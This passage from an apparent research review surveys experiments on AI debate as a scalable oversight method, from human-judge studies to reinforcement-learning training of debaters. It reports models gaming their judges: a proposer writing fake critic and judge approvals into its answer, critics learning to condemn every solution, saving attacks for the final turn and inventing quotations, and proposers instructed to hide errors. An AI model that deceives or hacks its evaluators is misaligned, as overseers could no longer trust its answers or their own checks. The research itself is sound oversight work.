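All these studies used questions with known answers, and in each debate one side defended a true answer and the other a false one. During real training, both answers may be wrong. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael (2024) said that researchers had done little work on how a judge should choose between two wrong answers to push the model in the right direction. The questions also suited debate because a few quotations or facts could settle them.

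None of the debaters had trained against the judges. The students in New York were good at arguing and competed on a leaderboard, but Michael's team warned that the students might have missed dishonest strategies that would beat any honest opponent. The AI debaters were probably worse at lying than they could have been. Carro's team required them to defend a consistent general position because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have ended up agreeing. If the dishonest debaters were unusually weak, these experiments overestimate how well people would judge debates between systems trained to win.

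The judges were also lay people, and most of them spent only a few minutes on each question. Experts might do better, but they would also know more to begin with, so testing debate on them requires harder questions. Samuel Bowman, who worked on the New York studies, made this point in the slides for his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wanted to use graduate-level science questions that scientists from other fields cannot answer reliably even with a search engine, but he expected full demonstrations to require better language models. Models have since become good enough at such questions, yet the later studies with human judges used claims about COVID-19 and short statements about technology.

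Michael's judges reached 84%, short of the 90% that Barnes and colleagues had aimed for in 2020. Rahman and colleagues note that human judges in a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and others reached up to 88% on similar reading questions. In both reading studies, the debaters could quote from a text that the judges had not seen. When judges assessed factual claims about the real world, they were right 70% of the time in Rahman's study. In Carro's, the figure was about 59% for all the people who answered straight after a debate. A reward that is wrong 30% or 40% of the time can still train a model if the errors are random. It becomes dangerous if the errors follow a pattern that the debaters can learn, and the debaters in these experiments had no chance to learn one.

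## Experiments with model judges and untrained debaters

A model judge costs far less than a person, so researchers can run thousands of debates and vary the judge's ability. They can also optimize the debaters' arguments to some extent without the cost of training, by using best-of-*N* selection, in which a debater drafts *N* arguments and submits the one that scores highest.

### Debates about a hidden text

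Akbir Khan and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used reading questions from the same source as the New York University studies. The debaters could see the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which software checked against the text. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 48% of the time without one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one.

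Without a debate, the model judges were only guessing between two answers, so that baseline was easy to beat. The judges were also biased towards longer arguments and towards answers in certain positions, and they accepted unverified quotations despite warnings. Khan's team reduced these biases, for example by limiting the length of arguments and averaging verdicts over both orders of the answers. But the team had to discover each bias before correcting it, and a debater in training might discover other biases before researchers do.

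The study's most important result is that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Khan's team measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won, and increased it partly through best-of-*N* selection. The 2018 proposal depends on this relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy, and Michael's team had suggested it a few months earlier after comparing human debaters with GPT-4. It was a specific prediction that could have failed, and it held, at least for questions about a hidden text.

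Debate's lead over consultancy in the same study is less informative. Michael pointed out in his 2024 talk that the model judge chose the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, although that answer was wrong in half the sessions.

### Debates with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the gains extended beyond reading questions. They added mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, and used weaker models as judges than as debaters. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. It also beat a judge answering alone when the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed when nothing was hidden from the judge. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in Khan's study. When debaters and consultants chose their own answers, judges accepted wrong answers less often after debate than after consultancy.

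The mixed results matter because debate is meant mainly for cases where the judge reasons less well than the debaters. A judge needs no special skill to use a genuine quotation in which a character discusses a plot, but to settle a dispute over a mathematical proof, it needs the ability it lacks, which is telling which of two arguments is valid.

According to the 2018 theory, debate should help here too, by narrowing the dispute to a step that the judge can check. Most of these experiments don't force the debaters to narrow the dispute. They use free-form debate, in which each side can say what it likes, so poor results count more against that format than against the recursive protocols that theorists have since designed. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the free-form format.

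A weaker model can stand in for a supervisor who reasons less well than the debaters. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the model may be too weak to follow the arguments, in which case its verdicts are mostly noise. An experiment with a very weak judge may therefore fail for a reason that would not apply to a competent person.

### Estimates for larger gaps in ability

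*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how oversight changes as the gap widens. It treats oversight as a game between a "Guard" that supervises and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. In the debate game, the Guard judges while two Houdinis argue over questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The other three games involve the social deduction game Mafia, hidden flaws in code, and a simulated war.

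More capable Guards were better at judging debates, but more capable Houdinis were no better at fooling them. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because both debaters improve together and their gains cancel out. This result supports debate, since a supervisor who relies on a single adviser has no opposing debater to offset the adviser's growing persuasiveness. Khan's result supports debate more strongly, because better debaters made the judge more accurate.

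The study then estimates how often nested oversight would succeed, where a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. It measures the gap in strength in Elo points, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for each one lost. When the final system is 400 points above the first supervisor, the estimated success rate is about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games. All the rates fall as the gap grows.

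These numbers are more useful for comparing the games than for forecasting. A more capable judge is more likely to know the answer to a TruthfulQA question before the debate starts, so part of its improvement may not come from judging arguments better. The estimates also depend on the debaters actually opposing each other. Engels and colleagues exclude this incentive problem from their study, but training would have to solve it.

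### From a negative result to a condition for success

A group at Palaestra Research tested debate on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, and published three accounts of the work within five months. The first, *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (February 2026), reported mostly negative results. Elasky and Nakasako used small models to judge somewhat larger ones on programming problems and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge the proposed answers without any arguments usually worked at least as well as either method.

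Debate did the most harm when both debaters were wrong. In one set of programming tests, two debaters each defended their own solution. The judge approved 30% of the wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge saw two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Most earlier experiments could not reveal this problem, because one debater always argued for the true answer.

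By May the group was using stronger models and harder problems, and getting better results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees. The two then exchange speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges the solution. The paper compares this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

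The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that received it. A judge that approves everything scores poorly on this measure. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

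Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairs of models, and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the gains, on programming problems, fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they consider the smaller figure more reliable. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is the more valuable kind of improvement for training.

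In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition-style mathematics, bringing the number of comparisons to eight.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
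| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

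Debate made judges significantly more accurate than consultancy in five of the eight rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. It scored clearly higher than the answer alone in four rows, and this comparison was least favourable in mathematics. There, the consultant's speeches made every judge less accurate, so debate could beat consultancy without helping the judge. With gpt-oss, for example, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution.

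The table also shows that one critique did about as well as a full debate. In the three May pairs that benefited from debate, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit on the programming problems, so the gain came from the critic's assessment rather than from the extra text. Speeches that don't change the verdict might still be useful in training, but these experiments did not test that.

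### Whether the judge checks the critic or copies it

The May paper explains the split between the pairs by two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges mostly stopped checking. The smaller gpt-oss model worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The successful judges did so in at least 78% of cases under every format.

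The June post puts more weight on the judge's ability. It says that debate works once the judge is above a certain level, which depends on the subject. Below that level, judges only summarise the arguments, or make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they try to check them. This account fits the results for gpt-oss, with which debate improved on consultancy in mathematics but not in programming. But a threshold that varies by subject also makes the account hard to test, because if researchers find the threshold only by seeing whether debate worked, the account will fit any result.

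The two accounts also differ on what successful judges do. In the May paper, these judges treat the critic's opinion as a claim to check. In June, Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of debate's benefit probably came from judges "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic. One of the successful judges, Qwen3.5-35B, identified 87.5% of the relevant cases when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of that difference must be due to harder questions, since those are the ones critics get wrong.

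Other results in the May paper also suggest copying. With a critic present, the successful judges' macro-F1 was always within three points of the critic's own. A judge that checked the critic's claims should catch some of its mistakes and score higher than the critic. The judge's ability also made little difference when there was a critic to follow. On the programming problems, replacing the judge with a model as strong as the debaters raised the score after debate only from 0.833 to 0.837, but raised the score after consultancy from 0.692 to 0.805.

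Copying a good critic is a sensible way for a judge to label answers today, but it seriously weakens these experiments as a test of debate. The critic was free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win, so it had little reason to mislead the judge. A reader of the June post objected that the setup was "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version was not adversarial and said they hoped to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial debate. A debater rewarded for winning may give a false opinion whenever the judge will believe it, and copying a sincere critic is no evidence that a judge can resist this.

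### Selecting the best of many solutions and critiques

Arcadia Alignment's 2026 study used critics that had to argue against the proposer, and it looked at what happened to the proposer's answers as well as the verdicts. The debaters were mainly copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model. The 28 questions covered programming, ARC-AGI puzzles and proofs in Lean. The group chose questions that Sonnet solved sometimes but not reliably, to leave room for improvement.

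The method, nested best-of-*N*, imitates training on both sides:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each one. Some versions add 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. The judge gives a probability that each solution is correct after reading the arguments about it.
3. A simulated critic draws *m* critiques of a solution and uses the one that lowers this probability most. The average result is the solution's value.
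4. A simulated proposer draws *n* solutions and submits the one with the highest value.
5. The researchers calculate how often the submitted solution is actually correct.

Raising *n* or *m* simulates a proposer or critic under more pressure to win, and neither requires new text. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the chance of submitting the one with rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

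With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the proposer submits the top-ranked solution 18% of the time and one of the top ten 89% of the time. Generating all the text for the version with rebuttals cost about $500 per question, which helps explain why there were only 28 questions.

Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score improved accuracy on the ARC-AGI puzzles by about 20 points. On programming problems, it raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, so judge hacking occurred even without training. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on both the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy further on programming and ARC-AGI. These gains were larger than those from giving the proposer the same amount of extra text to think in, so additional computation alone doesn't explain them.

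On the Lean proofs, rebuttals had the opposite effect. They made the judge more willing to approve the proposer's work, but made that work less accurate. Extra thinking helped the proposer more than debate did. A computer can check such proofs, so nobody needs a judge for them in practice, but the result shows that another round of argument can also give a proposer who is wrong another chance to persuade the judge.

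Rebuttals succeeded elsewhere, which seems to conflict with the Palaestra results. One likely reason is that the critics had different instructions. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, so they attacked correct solutions as well as wrong ones, and an honest proposer needed a chance to answer. Palaestra's critics could agree with a correct solution, so rebuttals had much less to correct. An experiment with both kinds of critic on the same problems could test this explanation.

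Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. An ordinary critic, instructed to attack but under no further pressure to win, produced most of the benefit. This is awkward for the theory, which gives the critic's incentive to win a central role, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The critiques were also selected from a limited pool, so stricter selection made the estimates noisier. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger critics may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the weaker ones.

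A commenter on the study later separated two possible benefits of generating more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques greatly improved accuracy. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except in programming debates with rebuttals. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging out noise in the judge's scores, which does not require two debaters with opposed interests.

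One of the study's examples shows that a persuasive critique can have little to do with the truth. The problem asks how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from the single worked example in the question. Two critiques tested the formula on a star with two arms, each one step long, where it gives 6. The first critique's own calculation also gave 6, so it offered no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The second critique's calculation gave 4, so it called the formula wrong, and the judge gave the solution no chance of being correct.

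Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a success, but the correct number is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the end of either arm and, on average, four more to reach the end of the other. Both critiques contained a miscalculation, and the second happened to support the right verdict. An invented counterexample could likewise lead the judge to reject a correct solution, unless the proposer can reply or the judge redoes the calculation.

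Selection also works on one question at a time, unlike training, so it cannot show whether a model would learn a trick that fools the judge on every question. The debaters could not reason privately, and critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious of the real one too. The main judge answered with a single word. Letting it reason first made little difference on the programming problems, except that the judge became harder to fool when there was no critic.

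### The pixel game with a consultant

An August 2026 study extended the digit experiment from the original debate paper by adding a comparison it lacked, a single adviser who chooses all the evidence. The researchers divided small images into 36 cells and let the judge see four. The images were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and colour photographs, each in an ordinary version and an altered version that made simple statistical cues useless.

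They used quantilizers to control how hard the advisers optimised against the judge. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of always taking the best one. If the fraction is the whole set, the choice is random, and as the fraction shrinks, the adviser optimises harder.

When the judge was trained only on random cells and then left unchanged, harder optimisation made the consultant's answers less accurate on all six sets of images, by 3.1% to 22.8%, because the consultant found cells that misled the judge. Debate stayed about equally accurate at every level of optimisation, and at the highest level it was 4.8% to 22.9% more accurate than the consultant. But at its best, debate was at most 2.9% more accurate than an unoptimised consultant, which in effect averaged the judge's output over many random selections of cells. The opponent prevented most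 of the accuracy loss from optimisation but added very little beyond that, which fits the finding about averaging critiques.

Debate lost its advantage when researchers also trained the judge, using the evidence the game produced. On the handwritten digits, a trained judge that saw only the chosen cells was right 95.8% of the time with a consultant. When a critic chose half the cells, the judge's accuracy was 92.3% if each side chose once and 85.2% if they alternated. The judge used the structure of the debate, because its accuracy fell to 87.0% and 73.7%, respectively, when the researchers hid which side had revealed each cell. Still, half its evidence came from an opponent that attacked true answers as well as false ones.

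Picking cells is very different from arguing, and these advisers searched through the possible moves in a way no language model can. Human judges also can't retrain over thousands of rounds. The experiment does suggest a better control for future studies, which is to train the judge as carefully for consultancy as for debate. Otherwise, debate may look better only because a lone adviser can easily exploit an untrained judge.

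### Conditions known in advance and conditions found later

The 2018 paper suggested that judges might need a minimum level of ability, and that above it the debaters' skill would limit the method. Khan's results support the claim about debaters' skill for tasks where the judge can't see the text. Kenton's results support it more weakly, but on a wider range of tasks. The Palaestra group's threshold for judges is a version of the 2018 paper's minimum, but the group located it using the results it is meant to explain. In Worrall's terms, those results can't also count as evidence for the threshold.

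Researchers also found out afterwards how much debate's success depends on an information gap, where the debaters have information the judge lacks. The original digit experiment used this gap as a substitute for a gap in reasoning, on the assumption that results would carry over, but so far they have carried over poorly. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This narrows the claim for debate, but it also predicts that on new tasks debate should help where one quotation or fact can settle the dispute, and much less where the judge has to follow a chain of reasoning.

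The condition that the critic must outperform the judge came after the negative results of February, and it rests on five pairs of models. It is easier to test than the threshold, because researchers can measure how well both models classify solutions before a debate. They could choose new pairs, use those measurements to predict which would benefit, and then run the debates to check. The judges and critics should come from different families, since related models may miss the same errors.

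None of these studies establishes that the condition would hold on work without checkable answers. A research note from November 2026 found little or no benefit from debate in detecting flawed research. The original theory also requires that the proposer give better answers when the critic tries harder to win, and selection experiments have not confirmed this. Selecting from ten or twenty samples may apply too little pressure to reveal the effect, which is one reason to train the debaters.

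## Training models to win debates

The 2018 proposal predicts what happens when two systems learn from a judge's verdicts, so experiments that train debaters this way test it most directly. The debaters can try thousands of arguments during training and keep whatever wins, including tricks that no researcher thought to look for. These experiments also show whether self-play stabilizes and whether the proposer's answers improve.

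### Early training on hidden texts

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained debaters based on Claude 2, using reading comprehension questions about a text that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one argument for an assigned answer without seeing its opponent's argument. Its reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the judge's score for the opponent's answer. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers as labels. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained without any arguments stayed at about 67%. More skilful debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the improvement probably came from training the judge.

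Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had more success with similar questions. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, and their judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had tuned on human verdicts and then left unchanged. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four points (p < 10⁻⁶), but training consultants to persuade the same judge did not raise it.

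Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the text as they had before training, while trained consultants mostly repeated their earlier quotations. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with a different model as judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one judge. This was early evidence that training against an opponent discourages judge hacking.

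Refutation seems to have contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches from two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after a debate, and debates without replies worked as well as debates with them. The judge apparently benefited from seeing evidence for both answers. That benefit doesn't depend on refutation, so it only weakly supports the 2018 hypothesis. Both studies assigned debaters their answers, so neither could show whether training leads a system to answer correctly.

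### Critics that attacked every solution

A small study in 2026 removed both the hidden text and the assigned answers. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics. Another copy criticised the solutions, and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each was correct. Debates had two or four turns, with the critic always last. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy and with training on the true answers, which they expected to set an upper limit.

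Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate led to higher final accuracy than consultancy but lower than training on true answers. With the Qwen3-30B judge, all four methods gave similar results, because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

In the four-turn debates, however, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 training steps. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. The critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct and then condemn it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same problem appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

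The proposer was able to keep improving while the verdicts got worse because training compares eight debates about the same question and reinforces the solutions that score above the average. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones. The judge is then wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution still wins five times as often as a wrong one, so training still favours it. The proposer would stop learning only if the attacks worked equally well on correct and wrong solutions.

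The researchers described their results as signs of life. The published curves come from a single random seed. The researchers were hoping for a positive result, and they spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. They also had no run with an untrained critic, so they could not show that training the critic helped.

The questions were also rather easy. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the model could already solve most of them, and they think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to work within that limit.

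### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton's team used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, which never received any training. The team compared four ways of training the same model:

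- In the baseline, the proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- In debate, a critic responds to the solution before the judge decides.
- In debate with a rebuttal, the proposer also answers the critic.
- In training on true answers, a program checks the final answer and there is no judge.

One model played both debaters, a proposer and a critic, and could reason privately before speaking in either role. Each training batch contained about as many proposer solutions as critic responses. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward for exceeding it.

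The team measured the judge's quality by the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. This treats each verdict as a prediction about whether the answer is correct:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

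This measure reveals hacking that simple accuracy can hide. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of them and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90% and its MCC is 0.73. If the proposer then learns to fool the judge, the judge might accept 74 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 77%, but MCC falls to 0.24, because the judge now accepts almost every answer.

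The judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate. The proposer's accuracy rose more slowly under debate, but it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, whereas in the baseline it peaked and then fell.

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
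| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton's team says that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the difference between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers, so the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The percentage is less certain than it looks because the gap is small and its upper end comes from a single run. If that run's true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap.

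The two-point lead over the baseline is also uncertain. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The way the team chose the peaks could also favour debate, because random variation has more chances to produce a high value on a curve that stays flat for a long time than on one that quickly rises and falls.

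The plateau matters more than the peak, as Kenton's team also argues. Finding the peak requires the true answers, which developers would not have on the tasks debate is meant for, so they would have to stop training at an arbitrary point. With the baseline, they might well stop after accuracy had fallen, while with debate the stopping point would make little difference.

### What the two sides learned

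One of the baseline's winning solutions shows how the judge went wrong. In the problem, a boss gives a secretary nine letters during the day, numbered 1 to 9, placing each new one on top of the pile. The secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The model answered 128, reasoning that any of the first seven letters might remain and that there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to choose them. It then added imaginary comments from a critic who found no flaws and a judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the solution.

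The model had counted only the orders in which letter 9 is the first one typed after lunch. But the secretary might already have typed it, or it might arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one. Adding these up over all 128 possible sets of remaining letters gives 704.

A real critic can point out that kind of mistake. In one debate about the minimum value of an expression, the proposer's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive solutions. In fewer than 100 words, the critic correctly pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at the proposer's chosen value, so that minimum was impossible. The judge rejected the answer.

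Not all the critiques were this good. Critics learned to point out skipped steps, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. They often conceded early in training but rarely later. Some had instructions to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and others to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, both groups behaved the same way.

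That finding weakens the case for debate built on untrained critics. Elasky and colleagues' judges seem largely to have trusted the opinions of such critics, but once a critic is rewarded for winning, it stops giving an honest opinion, even when instructed to.

The word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without one, critiques became much longer, the judge favoured the longer critiques, and the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The paper concludes that judge hacking is "probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. The critic has a natural advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every attack.

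Adding a critic gave the proposer a reason to write solutions that survive criticism, but it also created a second player who, like the proposer, gained from fooling the judge. The 150-word limit restrained the critic, but a subtle mistake may take more words than that to explain. Even with the limit, critics became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy held steady.

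A further experiment tested whether the critic could learn to be useful if its reward depended on the truth. The team froze the proposer and trained the critic with two different rewards. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It could recognise the truth but had trouble convincing the judge. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind. Either would be a problem for a method that depends on the truth being easier to defend.

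### Weaker judges, rebuttals and instructions to lie

Kenton's team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline model hacked this judge faster, and debate also became less reliable. Adding a rebuttal brought the proposer's accuracy nearly back to what two-turn debate had achieved with the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

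This is encouraging, because debate is supposed to help most when the judge is weak. But in the debates, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Proposers replied in capital letters and accused the critic of dishonesty. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when there was a rebuttal.

The order of speakers may explain why an extra exchange helped here and not in the smaller Qwen study. Kenton's team gave the proposer the last word, so a proposer with a correct answer could respond to a false attack. In the Qwen study's four-turn debates, the critic had the last word and learned to save its attack for that turn. The studies differed in many other ways, but this explanation would be easy to test by changing only the final speaker.

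The team also told some proposers to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first they obeyed, though not always skilfully. One wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, they ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as proposers with normal instructions. They probably did this because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer.

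According to the paper's abstract, "debate incentives override prompted misalignment". But baseline proposers, which faced no critic, also stopped following the instruction, so the experiment mainly shows that rewards override instructions. Debate kept its advantage over the baseline afterwards. Kenton's team calls this a relatively mild test because it involved instructions rather than dishonest habits learned in earlier training.

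When both players had instructions to mislead and the judge was weak, only the proposer stopped misleading. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, but the proposer's accuracy still peaked at roughly the usual level. As in the Qwen study, a dishonest critic seriously damaged the judge's verdicts but did much less harm to the proposer's answers.

### Whether slower learning explains the result

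The slower hacking may have a simpler explanation. Kenton's team cut the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, to a quarter of the baseline's for debate because training two players together would otherwise have been unstable. Only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so, very roughly, each step of debate training changed the solutions about one-eighth as much as a baseline step did. If the runs were equally long, a whole debate run would then correspond to the first 12.5% of a baseline run. The baseline model was routinely impersonating the judge by 30% of the way through its run, so a model that learned eight times more slowly might never have reached that point.

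But accuracy reached a higher peak with debate and then stayed level for more than half the run. If debate had only slowed learning, accuracy should have approached the same peak more slowly. The team also matched proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other. Proposers stopped clearly improving about 40% of the way through training and critics after about 25%, with no obvious sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. This suggests that the game had settled, which was the hope in the 2018 proposal, though the two players were not both honest.

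A lower learning rate could still have caused part of the benefit, because smaller steps can lead to a better result, not just the same result later. The collapse in the runs without a word limit suggests that a low rate doesn't prevent hacking by itself, but the paper does not give the learning rate for those runs. A control would train the baseline at the lower rate for long enough to match the total amount of learning, but the paper's three baseline runs differ only in their random seeds. Without that control, the plateau is good evidence that this training recipe resists hacking, but weaker evidence that the critic is the reason.

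### Whether the critic needs training

If debate works for the reason the theory gives, the critic should have to improve along with the proposer. Kenton's team found some support for this in preliminary experiments, where debate with frozen critics did no better than the baseline. The team concluded that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. Arcadia Alignment, however, had found that stronger critiques made no measurable difference with best-of-*N* selection.

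The two findings may be compatible, because only a model in training can apply what worked on one question to another. Another result from Kenton's team suggests that tricks for fooling a judge carry over to new questions very well. When the model trained on true answers, it earned much higher rewards on the training problems than on new ones. The difference was much smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts. The team's explanation is that the judge has similar weaknesses on all questions, whereas each mathematics problem needs its own solution. A proposer could presumably learn a frozen critic's weaknesses in the same way.

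The evidence for training the critic is thin, though. Kenton's team mentions the frozen critics in one sentence and gives no figures for them. The team accessed these critics through an interface, so they may have differed from the trained critics in ability as well as in training. A cleaner experiment would start with two identical critics under the same word limit and train only one of them. If the proposer did equally well against both, researchers could drop the hardest part of debate training, but they would lose the main reason for describing debate as a game between equals.

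### Training on prover-estimator debate

Kenton's team and the Qwen study both used free-form criticism. In *When Debate Fails*, presented at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou instead used prover-estimator debate, in which one side splits a claim into subclaims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. They started with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and later tried models with three and eight billion parameters. The questions were about stories of several thousand words. More capable models decided whether the final subclaims were true.

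They rewarded the estimator directly for accurate probabilities. They updated it every round and the prover only every fifth round, following the theorists' advice to let the estimator adapt to each version of the prover. Even so, almost nothing worked as the theory assumes.

| The theory assumes that | In training |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its estimates varied widely and did not reliably improve |
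| Subclaims support the claim they come from | Many subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| The prover learns to exploit bad estimates | The prover hardly changed, and its average reward was zero or negative |
| The final check is reliable | The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were close to 50% at every stage, even though it could read the story. Its accuracy with the smallest model stayed around 60%.

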